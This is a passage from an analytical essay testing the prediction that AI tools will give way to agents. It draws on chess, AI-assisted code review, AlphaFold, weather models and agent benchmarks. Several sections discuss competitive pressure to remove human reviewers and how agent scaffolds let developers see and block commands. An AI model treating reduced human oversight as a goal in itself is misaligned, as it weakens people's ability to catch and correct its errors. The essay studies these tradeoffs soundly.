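| 2,500 minutes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25,000 minutes | 50 | 410 | 500 |

The threshold is the same whatever share of outputs the reviewer checks, because it is the 50 minutes a review takes divided by the 2 percent chance that it catches an error. So if she picks outputs at random, checking one in five never saves the most time. She should check everything if an error would waste more time than the threshold, and nothing otherwise. Checking some of the outputs makes sense if she can tell which are risky, or if she needs a sample to find out how common errors are. A bank might let an AI change the colour of a button without review but have a person read every change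 to its payment system.

In medicine, by contrast, human review can be worth its cost even when the AI rarely makes errors. American officials commonly value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, a 50-minute review of an AI's treatment plan costs about $167, so it is worth doing if it prevents at least one death in every 78,000 plans. Suppose 2 percent of the plans contained a fatal error that the doctor would catch. If the AI became a thousand times more reliable, it would make one such error in 50,000 plans, and the review would still be worth doing.

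An undetected error can do even more harm in aviation, since a single one can kill everyone on board. But a person in the loop can also introduce errors. Gwern claims that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts that having a pilot makes a flight safer on balance. We can't tell whether he's right from the share of accidents that pilots cause, because that share can rise as equipment becomes more reliable, even if pilots are improving too, and it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. In 2009, for example, birds disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River with no deaths. To find out whether pilots help on balance, we would have to compare airliners with and without them, but all passenger airliners have pilots.

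### Humans and computers at chess

Chess does allow this comparison, because people and computers have each played it alone and have also played it together as teams. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. He explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he hoped to produce the best chess ever played by combining the strengths of people and machines.

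According to Gwern, chess grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players relied mostly on the computer and chose among the moves it suggested. Around 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Eventually people had little to do except prepare openings.

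There is good evidence that mixed teams of people and chess programs lost their advantage over programs alone, but not for when they lost it. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes eight "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, which people, programs and mixed teams could all enter. Mixed teams consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any human. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* reports that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won in 2005. It says the teams' advantage ended in the mid-2010s, but gives no evidence for that date.

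A tournament victory also shows only that the best team beat the best programs that entered. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later, stronger program to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched the stronger program's choice, but they came out slightly behind on the average size of their mistakes. The computers came out ahead on that measure because of a series of test matches played with more thinking time, so the comparison is a little unfair to the teams. Even so, a human partner seems to have added much less than the list of winners suggests.

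*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people's results in ordinary chess, in teams with computers, and in tournaments where the computers played by themselves after people had chosen and tuned them. When computers were involved, skill at selecting and adjusting the programs predicted success, and skill at chess no longer did. Programs have since taken over some of that selecting and adjusting. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten chess programs, switches to another when one gets stuck, and plays better than the original program alone.

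*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes between a human-AI team that outperforms the human alone and one that also outperforms the AI alone. The human gains from having help in both cases, but the team is worth keeping for its results only in the second. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of experiments on many tasks, which found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but the teams did no better than the stronger partner alone.

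A person who corrects a program's mistakes can start doing more harm than good as the program improves, even if the person's own skill stays the same. Suppose a player corrects half of a program's mistakes and replaces 1 percent of its good moves with bad ones. If the program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 moves, the player corrects 50 and adds nine. If a better program makes only ten, the player corrects five and adds about ten.

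Chess is an unusually good case for leaving people out, because the rules fix the goal and contain all the relevant facts. A doctor may know less than an AI about a cancer drug, but the patient still has to say whether six more months of life are worth the side effects. Ciancarini and Pareschi likewise think people can remain valuable for setting objectives and handling exceptions after they stop being useful for choosing moves.

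### A company that tried to double its output of code

Software is a good place to look for Amdahl's bottleneck, because AI now does much of the work and people still do much of the review. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before they become part of the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month.

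He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. Not all of the increase came from AI. The main estimate compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and finds that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods put the average effect at 14 and 18 percent, but the researchers think these understate a gain that grows as people use AI more.

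The company submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests overall, but had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became more superficial. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The company's human reviewers had in effect moved from reviewing nearly everything towards reviewing a sample, as in the 50-minute example.

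This didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests to undo earlier changes fell slightly, and developers weren't especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after merging code that AI had written. But these measures miss slower problems, such as code that works today but that nobody will understand when it breaks in two years. So we know roughly how much time the company saved on review, but not how much harm the mistakes it let through will do. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on what developers could spend on AI, and He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

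Reviewers elsewhere seem to be paying less attention too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The number of review comments per thousand lines fell for both groups. The fall for code without those traces suggests that reviewers are looking less closely in general, though AI may have helped write some of that code too.

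Programmers disagree about whether this is a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that one firm, StrongDM, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person should always make the final decision to accept a change. Each policy could be sensible for some kinds of code, since a mistake in a game's menu does far less harm than a mistake in a hospital's records.

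### From code to finished software

Review is only one of the stages between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of AI tool recorded 180 percent more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, which are versions ready for people to use.

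AI agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. The gain shrinks at nearly every stage, which Demirer and colleagues explain with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that comes after it. This low elasticity means extra code is a very poor substitute for the human effort needed to turn it into a product.

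A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how severe the limit can be. Let A be the amount of AI-written code and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. Even with infinite code, output rises by only 26 percent. Output could double in the 50-minute example because the worker could spend the time she saved reviewing more outputs, whereas here human effort doesn't increase.

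The 30 percent figure needs some caution, because a release can contain any number of changes and the developers may have put more into each one. The limit on releases is also partly a choice. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the most independent coding agents can't release software directly, so the study couldn't estimate their effect on releases. A company that let these agents release software might release much more, but also make more mistakes.

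An app that an agent publishes without human review might still not gain many users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in three of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may have been bad, or people may need longer to discover good ones. Either way, removing the human reviewer wouldn't give people more time to use the apps.

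These findings support both sides. At He's company, faster writing made review the next constraint, so the company gave much of the review to AI. This is the pressure Gwern predicts. Yet the marketplace results suggest that some of the remaining constraints come from what people want and notice, and a system can't remove those just by acting without permission.

### What keeps a person in the loop

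Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". How well people can resist that pressure depends partly on why they keep a person in the loop.

Laws can keep a person in the loop for a long time. American airlines must have at least two pilots on every passenger jet, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. European data-protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. But even when a law requires a person to sign off on a decision, it can't easily make them think about it. An official who has two minutes for each case will probably approve whatever the computer recommends, much as the company's reviewers approved more and more pull requests without comment.

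Distrust is a weaker barrier because it can fade with experience, as it may have among Waymo's passengers. Patients may also stop asking for a human radiologist if AI reads scans accurately for ten years.

Liability instead makes a company pay for the errors it lets through. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake, so it has a reason to check what its chatbot tells people. How much a company checks should depend on how much harm a mistake does. If an uncaught error wastes 500 minutes of work, as in the first row of the table, a firm that reviews everything spends 50 minutes per output, while a rival that reviews nothing loses an average of ten. The rival can compensate customers for its mistakes and still charge much less, so competition will tend to remove the reviewer here. There is little reason to regret this, because customers are better off.

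If an error causes a loss of 25,000 minutes, the careful firm still spends 50 minutes per output, but the rival now loses an average of 500. Competition then favours keeping the reviewer, provided that the rival bears the loss from its own mistakes. If strangers bear the loss, or nobody can trace it to the firm that caused it, the rival saves 50 minutes per output and can undercut the careful firm, even though its errors make other people lose ten times what it saves.

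## Whether acting makes a system better at learning and reasoning

A firm that is happy to keep its human reviewer might still replace a tool with an agent if the agent understood the work better. The second half of Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that it would, because a system that chooses what to observe, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more than one given a fixed set of data. If he is right, agents will outperform tools even at answering questions, which tools were supposed to do best.

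His main reason is that most data teaches a system very little. A program trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat gains almost nothing from another photo of a dog, but it could learn a lot from a second photo of a cat. A program that can choose its photos will therefore learn faster than one that can't.

### Seven tests instead of 99

An engineer wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a glue fails. She needs the answer to within one degree. If she has to choose all her tests in advance, she needs 99, one at each whole degree from 1 to 99.

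If she can choose each test after seeing the result of the last, she starts at 50 degrees. The glue fails, so she tries 25. It holds, so she tries 37.5. Each test halves the remaining range, and after seven tests the range is 100/128, or about 0.8 of a degree. To find the temperature within a tenth of a degree, she would need 999 tests if she fixed them all in advance, but only ten if she chose each one after seeing the last result. In general, finding a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε tests fixed in advance, or about log₂(1/ε) tests chosen one at a time.

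Few problems can be narrowed down this quickly. If a coin is in one of 100 boxes, opening an empty box rules out only that box. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the similar example of a needle in a haystack, where no method beats exhaustive search. Mistakes also do more damage when each test depends on the last. If a faulty thermometer misleads the engineer at 50 degrees, she will run her other six tests in the wrong half of the range, whereas one odd result would stand out if she tested all 99 temperatures.

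Even when choosing the tests helps enormously, the program that chooses them doesn't have to run them. It can display "try 37.5 degrees next", and the engineer can heat the glue and type in the result. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes much the same arrangement, in which the learning program picks the questions and an "oracle", such as a human annotator, answers them. So the gain comes from feedback, which a tool can get too.

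Running the tests in sequence is slower, though not all of the delay comes from the person. If each test takes a day, seven tests in sequence take a week, while an engineer with 99 ovens could run all the fixed tests at once. She could also run nine tests ten degrees apart on the first day and nine more inside the right gap on the second. A robot would save only the few minutes she spends reading the screen and setting the oven, because the glue would take just as long to heat. Those minutes hardly matter here, but they would be prohibitive for a system that needs a million attempts.

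### Choices inside a computation and actions on the world

Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include choices that a neural network makes during a calculation. The table sorts several kinds of choice from his list by what they change.

| Choice | Example | Effect outside the system |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to concentrate on | A translation program returns to an important word | None |
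| How long to compute | A program spends longer on a hard problem | None |
| Which stored examples to learn from | A program picks the photos it finds hardest | None |
| Which new data to collect | The next temperature for the glue | A test, which a person can run |
| What to attempt while learning a skill | A robot arm practises gripping a cup | Thousands of movements |

The evidence is strongest for choices that have no effect outside the system. The first row describes attention, which is central to the type of network behind today's language models. A chess program that searches further ahead in a complicated position is also choosing how to compute, and it does so without moving a piece. Results like these show that flexible computation and planning are useful, but not that a system reasons better when it can change things without a person's approval.

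The robot arm better shows how acting can help a system learn. Gwern points out that random arm movements would probably include no successful grips, because a grip requires a long sequence of precise movements. The system has to try its best guess, use the failure to improve it and try again. AlphaGo also improved through practice. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, and then games against itself raised it from professional to superhuman strength. Those games reached positions that never appeared in the human games, and they included too many moves for anyone to approve one at a time.

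However, AlphaGo practised inside a computer, and a system that learned by acting doesn't have to act afterwards. A Go player can use such a program only to show her the best move. So the builders of a tool may need to let it act during training, which is a smaller concession than letting it act in use. This is less helpful when there is no good simulator, as with tax policy, where nobody can simulate voters' reactions accurately enough for a program to practise on them.

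YouTube's recommendations fall between these cases. Gwern reports that the company replaced a system that predicted the next video someone would watch with one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. This is another case where a system learned from consequences while people acted, since it still only displayed suggestions and viewers decided what to click. But the account of its success is the company's own, and a system can get people to watch more without understanding them better.

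### The option of not acting

Gwern's short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose just to answer, avoids these details. Let T be all the ways a system could behave by only answering questions, and let A be all those ways plus the ones that involve acting. If V is the value of a way of behaving, then

the highest V in A ≥ the highest V in T

This is true, but it would be true of any extra ability. The same reasoning implies that a driver can never do worse in a powerful car than in a slow one, since she can always press the pedal gently, yet some people crash powerful cars. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers have to use whatever their training produces.

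Wrong actions can easily make an agent less valuable than a tool that only gives advice. Suppose carrying out the advice, rather than only giving it, adds $5 of value when the advice is right but costs $200 when it is wrong. If the system is wrong with probability p, acting gains 5(1 − p) − 200p dollars on average, which is positive only when p is below about 2.4 percent. An ideal agent would recognise the doubtful cases and leave them to a person. An agent that can't identify them and is wrong 3 percent of the time loses an average of $1.15 per case compared with a tool that gives the same advice.

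Collecting the data that the proof assumes may also require the system to take wrong actions, and a hospital can't let a system repeatedly delete patient records so that it learns not to. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing to train, and use some of their data to learn how to make the extra choices. He expects their advantages to outweigh these drawbacks as computing and data increase. Even so, a company with a fixed budget this year might get better answers by spending all of it on prediction.

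Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still think that the best agents and the best tools are equally intelligent.

### Feedback loops and subgoals

In *Why agents are powerful*, Kokotajlo (2022) tries to explain why systems that act would outperform systems that don't. He describes an agent as a learner connected to a planner. The planner's actions bring in data, which improves the learner, and resources such as money and computing power, which allow more planning. Better plans then bring in more of both, in a loop he compares to fire.

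The comparison with fire is useful partly because fires can go out. A log fire spreads only if each burning piece ignites at least one more, and Kokotajlo's loop grows only if each round produces more resources than it uses. After ten rounds, a system that turns every dollar of resources into $1.10 has 2.6 times what it started with, while one that turns every dollar into 90 cents has about a third.

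Kokotajlo thinks growing loops are common enough that, above some level of computing power, the most capable system will be an agent. He thinks developers could still build powerful systems without agency, but only by doing "something clever and costly". He calls this an empirical claim and admits he has offered nothing like a proof or a decisive study.

A company can run the same loop with a tool. Drivers who follow Google Maps send back information about traffic, which improves the directions and attracts more drivers. Gwern calls Google Maps a "secret agent" because Google tests and adjusts it to increase its use. But it seems at least as natural to call Google the agent and the map its tool.

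Kokotajlo expects AI agents to overtake people with tools anyway, because an agent can use the same tools and won't have to wait for a person. This follows if AI can do every part of the loop, including deciding what is worth pursuing, faster and better than people can. He assumes advanced AI will be able to do this, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it will.

In *AGI isn't just a technology*, Herd describes another pressure towards agency, that subgoals help a system solve problems. They let it work backwards from what it wants and split a large problem into smaller ones. A trip planned in six steps, with ten options at each, has a million possible sequences. If the planner knows that the traveller must have a visa after the third step, it can search the 1,000 sequences for the first three steps separately from the 1,000 for the last three, so it examines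 2,000 sequences instead of a million.

Subgoals greatly reduce the work of planning. A program that proves theorems can set itself a series of simpler results to prove first, without changing anything outside the computer. Subgoals therefore make a system better at planning, which is one part of agency, but its developers must still decide whether to let it act on its plans.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, shows that a system can become very good at something difficult by only predicting, without acting. It takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. Biologists want to know this shape because it largely determines what the protein does.

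Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on known protein sequences and structures, along with information about which sequences seem to evolve together (Fortune, 2025). AlphaFold doesn't run experiments or choose which proteins to study. Two of its creators shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and its free database holds more than 200 million predicted structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, estimate that about 218,000 articles use elements of AlphaFold in their methods.

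AlphaFold's effect on research is harder to measure. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures. Yet Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the total rate of such experiments has hardly changed. Both findings could be true if more productive researchers were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that this happened among structural biologists. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but matching can't remove every difference between those who adopted AlphaFold and those who didn't.

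Hill and Stein's most informative comparison is between proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold and proteins that already had one. The predictions provided new information only about the first group, and basic research on that group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second. Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), which summarises the study, suggests that biologists must first establish which proteins matter in a disease before companies will look for drugs that target them.

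AlphaFold also depended on people acting. Since the 1970s researchers have determined the structures of about 130,000 different proteins by experiment, and Hill and Stein say that a single structure can cost $100,000 or more. At that price, all of them would have cost about $13 billion. Google DeepMind could train a system that ran no experiments itself because thousands of biologists had already run them.

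Gwern's argument has some force when applied to the choice of future experiments. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, estimate that good AlphaFold predictions for a protein raised the number of new experimental structures by 41 percent, and follow-up structures for proteins already in the archive by 64 percent. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and structures with novel folds became less common. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that AlphaFold users submitted more unusual structures, so the evidence on novelty is mixed. Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI will learn from these experiments on familiar proteins and learn little about the rest.

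A tool could list the remote proteins it would learn most from, just as an AI that chose its own experiments might request them. But a laboratory that solves an obscure protein's structure pays the whole cost and gets little of the benefit to later AI systems. A research funder could fix this by paying for the structures on the list, without giving an AI control of a laboratory.

### Weather forecasts

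Weather forecasters now use prediction-only AI every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in February 2025. Traditional forecasts solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move, while AIFS learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. It predicts the state a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next.

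ECMWF said in an announcement reposted by GeoGarage (2025) that AIFS outperformed the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July 2025 the centre added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). In May 2026 it put into operation a second version of AIFS, which also predicts waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). This version's errors in wave height are about 10 percent smaller than those of the physics-based system, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues.

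The United States deployed its own AI weather models in December 2025. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that, in early results, a set of AI forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the traditional physics-based set. A hybrid of the two did better than either, which suggests that the physics still contributes something the AI hasn't learned.

AIFS also depends on the physics-based system for estimates of current weather. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that such models mostly depend on data from physics-based systems for both training and forecasting. When ECMWF changed how its physics-based system estimates current conditions, the first version of AIFS made errors up to 20 percent larger in near-ground temperatures in tests. Gwern expects this kind of weakness in a system that learns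 from fixed data. Clare and colleagues report that training the second version partly on the new estimates removed nearly all of the problem, without giving the system any power to act.

### Tasks with enough data, and tasks without it

Protein folding and weather forecasting both have plentiful past data, a question that stays the same, and answers that people can check. Weather forecasts are especially easy to check because the outcome of a one-day forecast is known the next day. Since June 2026, the US National Weather Service has published pages that compare its AI forecasts with observations (*Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026).

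It also helps that a forecast of rain doesn't change whether it rains. A traffic prediction can make itself wrong, because if thousands of drivers learn that a side street is clear, they will soon fill it. Gwern notes that people in many places, especially Los Angeles, accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse in this way.

Many tasks people would give a general AI are less like weather forecasting. A minister who wants to know whether a new tax will reduce smoking has only a few earlier cases to learn from, and tobacco companies will change their prices in response. Data can be scarce in science too. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast data-rich biology with physics, where the anomalies that might lead to a new theory are rare. They also expect clearer benefits from tools like AlphaFold than from tools that help scientists think of questions.

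More data of the same kind may not help with such tasks. Hospital records might show that patients who take a drug die more often, but only because doctors give it to the sickest patients. To find out whether the drug works, someone has to give it to some patients and not to others. AlphaFold and AIFS show that a system can become extremely good at prediction without acting, but they can't show that existing data is enough for every question. When it isn't, a tool can recommend a trial and doctors can run it.

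### Adding control to a system that predicts

An agent needs to be good at running a trial, while a tool that only recommends one does not. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) considers what is lost when developers train a model to predict text and only later make it act. The paper argues that prediction in animals developed as a way of controlling behaviour. A cat that misjudges a jump lands badly and adjusts the next one. A language model learns mainly from text people wrote, and its developers later add the scaffold that lets it act. The paper calls the boundary between the model and the scaffold the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body.

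One drawback is that information has to cross this boundary as text or code. A waiter carrying a full glass feels it tilt and corrects his hand at once. A model controlling a robot through a scaffold would receive information about the tilt only if an engineer had included it in the model's messages. Small changes to the format of those messages can also change what the model does on the same task. A capable model may therefore perform poorly until someone improves its scaffold.

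The model may also be a poor judge of whether its plans will work, because it has never tried to carry one out. This matters more in longer tasks, because a mistake can put the model in a situation that its training data hardly covers. Experts rarely make the silliest mistakes, so records of their work seldom show how to recover from them. Gwern gives the example of Go programs that learned only from human games and could respond badly to strategies that no sensible person would play.

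Recovering from mistakes is especially important in long tasks. If a system has a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake at each step and recovers immediately, it wastes an average of 0.1 steps in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. If a mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the task, it wastes an average of about 5 steps in the shorter task and 19 in the longer one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the waste.

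The paper also describes how the cut helps developers. Written records contain solutions that people found through long and difficult experience, so a model that learns from them doesn't have to rediscover everything by trial and error. Developers can also read the commands that cross the boundary and block dangerous ones. The paper treats services that leave control to people, such as Scientist AI, as one reasonable design among several.

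The paper is conceptual and doesn't test one design against another. It also leaves open whether learning from human records is enough for a reliable general agent. Its argument mostly concerns how well a system acts, so it gives less support to Gwern's further claim that acting would make the system better at answering questions. For example, a model that fails partway through booking a holiday may still explain the visa rules well.

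According to the paper, the division will probably weaken as companies train models on the results of the models' own commands. Decisions about when to try again, look something up or stop would then move from the scaffold into the model. This should make agents better at recovering from mistakes, because they will have made some in training. But developers would be able to see and change fewer of those decisions than when they were in the scaffold.

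## What happened when language models were given tools and longer tasks

Chat models came before reliable agents, so people have used general-purpose AI first with little agency and then with more. Nobody could make that comparison with fire or the power grid. The comparison is imperfect because the models also became far more capable in the same years, so some of the apparent benefit of agency comes from better models.

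### What the two sides predicted

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, Karnofsky claimed that general AI would be very useful as a tool, and that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how such AI would work. Later events can test both claims. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power or outrun rival teams. He replied that anyone who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the answer was security measures to stop them. So he saw that somebody might build agents, but he didn't expect this to be the norm.

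Yudkowsky replied only that a tool wasn't obviously how people should or would build general AI, a weaker prediction than people sometimes remember. Gwern later made the bolder prediction, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people would systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction*, posted in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to grade these predictions. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong. He said AI was more general than the defenders of tools had expected, but also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had thought so much general ability would require agency. Oliver Habryka objected that the models had learned to predict people, who are agents. Addison replied that testers had needed to coax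 GPT-4 into doing things that a system with even rudimentary agency should have done unprompted.

Kokotajlo thought the direction was already clear, and that the world would get agents unless people coordinated not to build them. He said he would count himself as very wrong if nobody had held AI back and the leading systems in 2028 were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions on their own or learn as they went. On the LessWrong version of the discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like generative AI early, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could.

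By November 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, according to OpenAI, and it mostly answered their questions. People seldom return every week to something useless, so Karnofsky's claim about absolute usefulness has held up well, though popularity is an imperfect measure of value. His default picture was accurate for a couple of years but has become steadily less so. Kokotajlo has already avoided the grade he feared, because agents now take long series of actions.

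Language-model agents are also unlike the agents in the 2012 debate, where an agent was a program that found the highest-scoring action and executed it. A contributor to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* recalled a thought experiment in which someone tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because more water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. The contributor argued that if general systems usually responded to instructions this way, GPT-4 should have made many silly mistakes of this kind, but it mostly showed decent common sense.

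### The same model with and without a loop

The ideal way to measure what agency adds is to give one model the same tasks with and without letting it act in a loop, then compare the results. Developers have done this for a few kinds of task.

In 2024 Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues built Agentless, a software repair system in which a fixed program, rather than the model, chose each step. The program prompted the model to identify suspicious files, then functions, then lines, and to write several possible repairs. It then ran tests on the repairs and chose one by vote. Agentless repaired 32 percent of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from public software projects. This was more than any open-source agent had repaired at the time, and it cost about 70 cents a bug.

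A closer comparison came at the end of that year, when two teams used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a set of 500 such problems called SWE-bench Verified. Agentless solved 50.8 percent. Anthropic's own loop, which let the model run commands and edit files in whatever order it chose, solved 49 percent, or nine fewer problems. The freedom to choose the next step seems to have added nothing. But Agentless did get feedback from tests, and its developers had exercised agency in designing it. They had worked out a good order of steps for repairing bugs and built it into the program, while Anthropic's loop left those choices to the model. They could do this because bug reports are all handled in much the same way.

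Zonghan Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Kimi-Dev* (2025). Their model solved 60.4 percent of the 500 problems with a fixed procedure. After further training on examples of agents at work, it solved 48.6 percent in a loop. The comparison favors the fixed procedure, which could generate dozens of candidate repairs for each bug, while the loop allowed only one attempt.

Agents have since improved enormously at this kind of work, but mainly because the models did. In September 2025 Anthropic reported 77.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a simple loop that again offered only a command line and a way to edit files. That is 28 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in much the same loop 11 months earlier. (Some of the rise may come from training data, since the problems are taken from public code.)

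The results for web search are more favourable to agency. For *BrowseComp* (2025), Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check, and tested several of the company's systems on them.

| System | Could it search the web? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.9% |
| o1, a model trained to reason at length | No | 9.9% |
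| Deep Research, an agent trained to browse | Yes | 51.5% |

Web access raised GPT-4o from about eight correct answers to 24. The better model, o1, got about 125 right without web access, so switching to a better model helped more than adding a browser. The largest gain came from Deep Research, a strong model that had learned to plan a search, read the results and change direction. That gain can't be credited to agency alone, because Deep Research also used a newer model than o1 and had been trained on similar questions.

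These figures suggest that the gain from agency varies. A loop gives a model more chances to use whatever judgement it has. If the model can't tell a promising search result from a useless one, 50 more searches will mostly add useless results.

By 2026, models could make better use of tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 very difficult academic questions, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40 percent without tools and 53 percent when it could search the web and run code. GPT-4o had scored about 3 percent without tools in the original test. Better models therefore added roughly 37 points, and tools added 13 more. Both gains are large, though a web search can sometimes turn up a published answer.

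The last two tests support Gwern's claim that a system that acts will give better answers. But the systems only look things up and do calculations, and a person then reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Karnofsky's tool could work this way too, since he was willing to let it search online. Getting the benefits seen in these tests would not require letting a system send emails, spend money or change anyone's files.

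### Half a million lines in 11 days

Tests that grade a model's answers don't measure the labour saved by running the model in a loop. AI agents took 11 days to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software. (Porting software means reworking it for a new language or system.) Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so the agents ported an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day.

Suppose a programmer had done this with a chat model of equal skill. In each exchange, she pastes in some code, gets 200 lines back, copies them into a file, tries to run them and reports the errors, which takes her three minutes. She would need about 2,700 exchanges, or 134 hours, if every piece worked the first time, and more than 1,300 hours, or about 33 working weeks, if each piece needed ten rounds of correction. She would contribute almost nothing beyond copying code, running it and reporting errors. Because the model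 would write the same code in both cases, the gain from agency here is very large and easy to separate from the gain from a better model.

Porting is a nearly ideal task for agents working in a loop. The old program shows what the new one should do, so agents can run the same input through both and compare the outputs. When the outputs differ, the agents have a specific mistake to correct and don't need a person to point it out.

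Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much less favourable task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer them. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors, who were best placed to judge the results, rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail at research, and authors may be hard to please about a question they have spent a year on.

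### How METR measures long tasks

Most of the evidence on longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large number of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and estimates how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

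METR's method amounts to fitting a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

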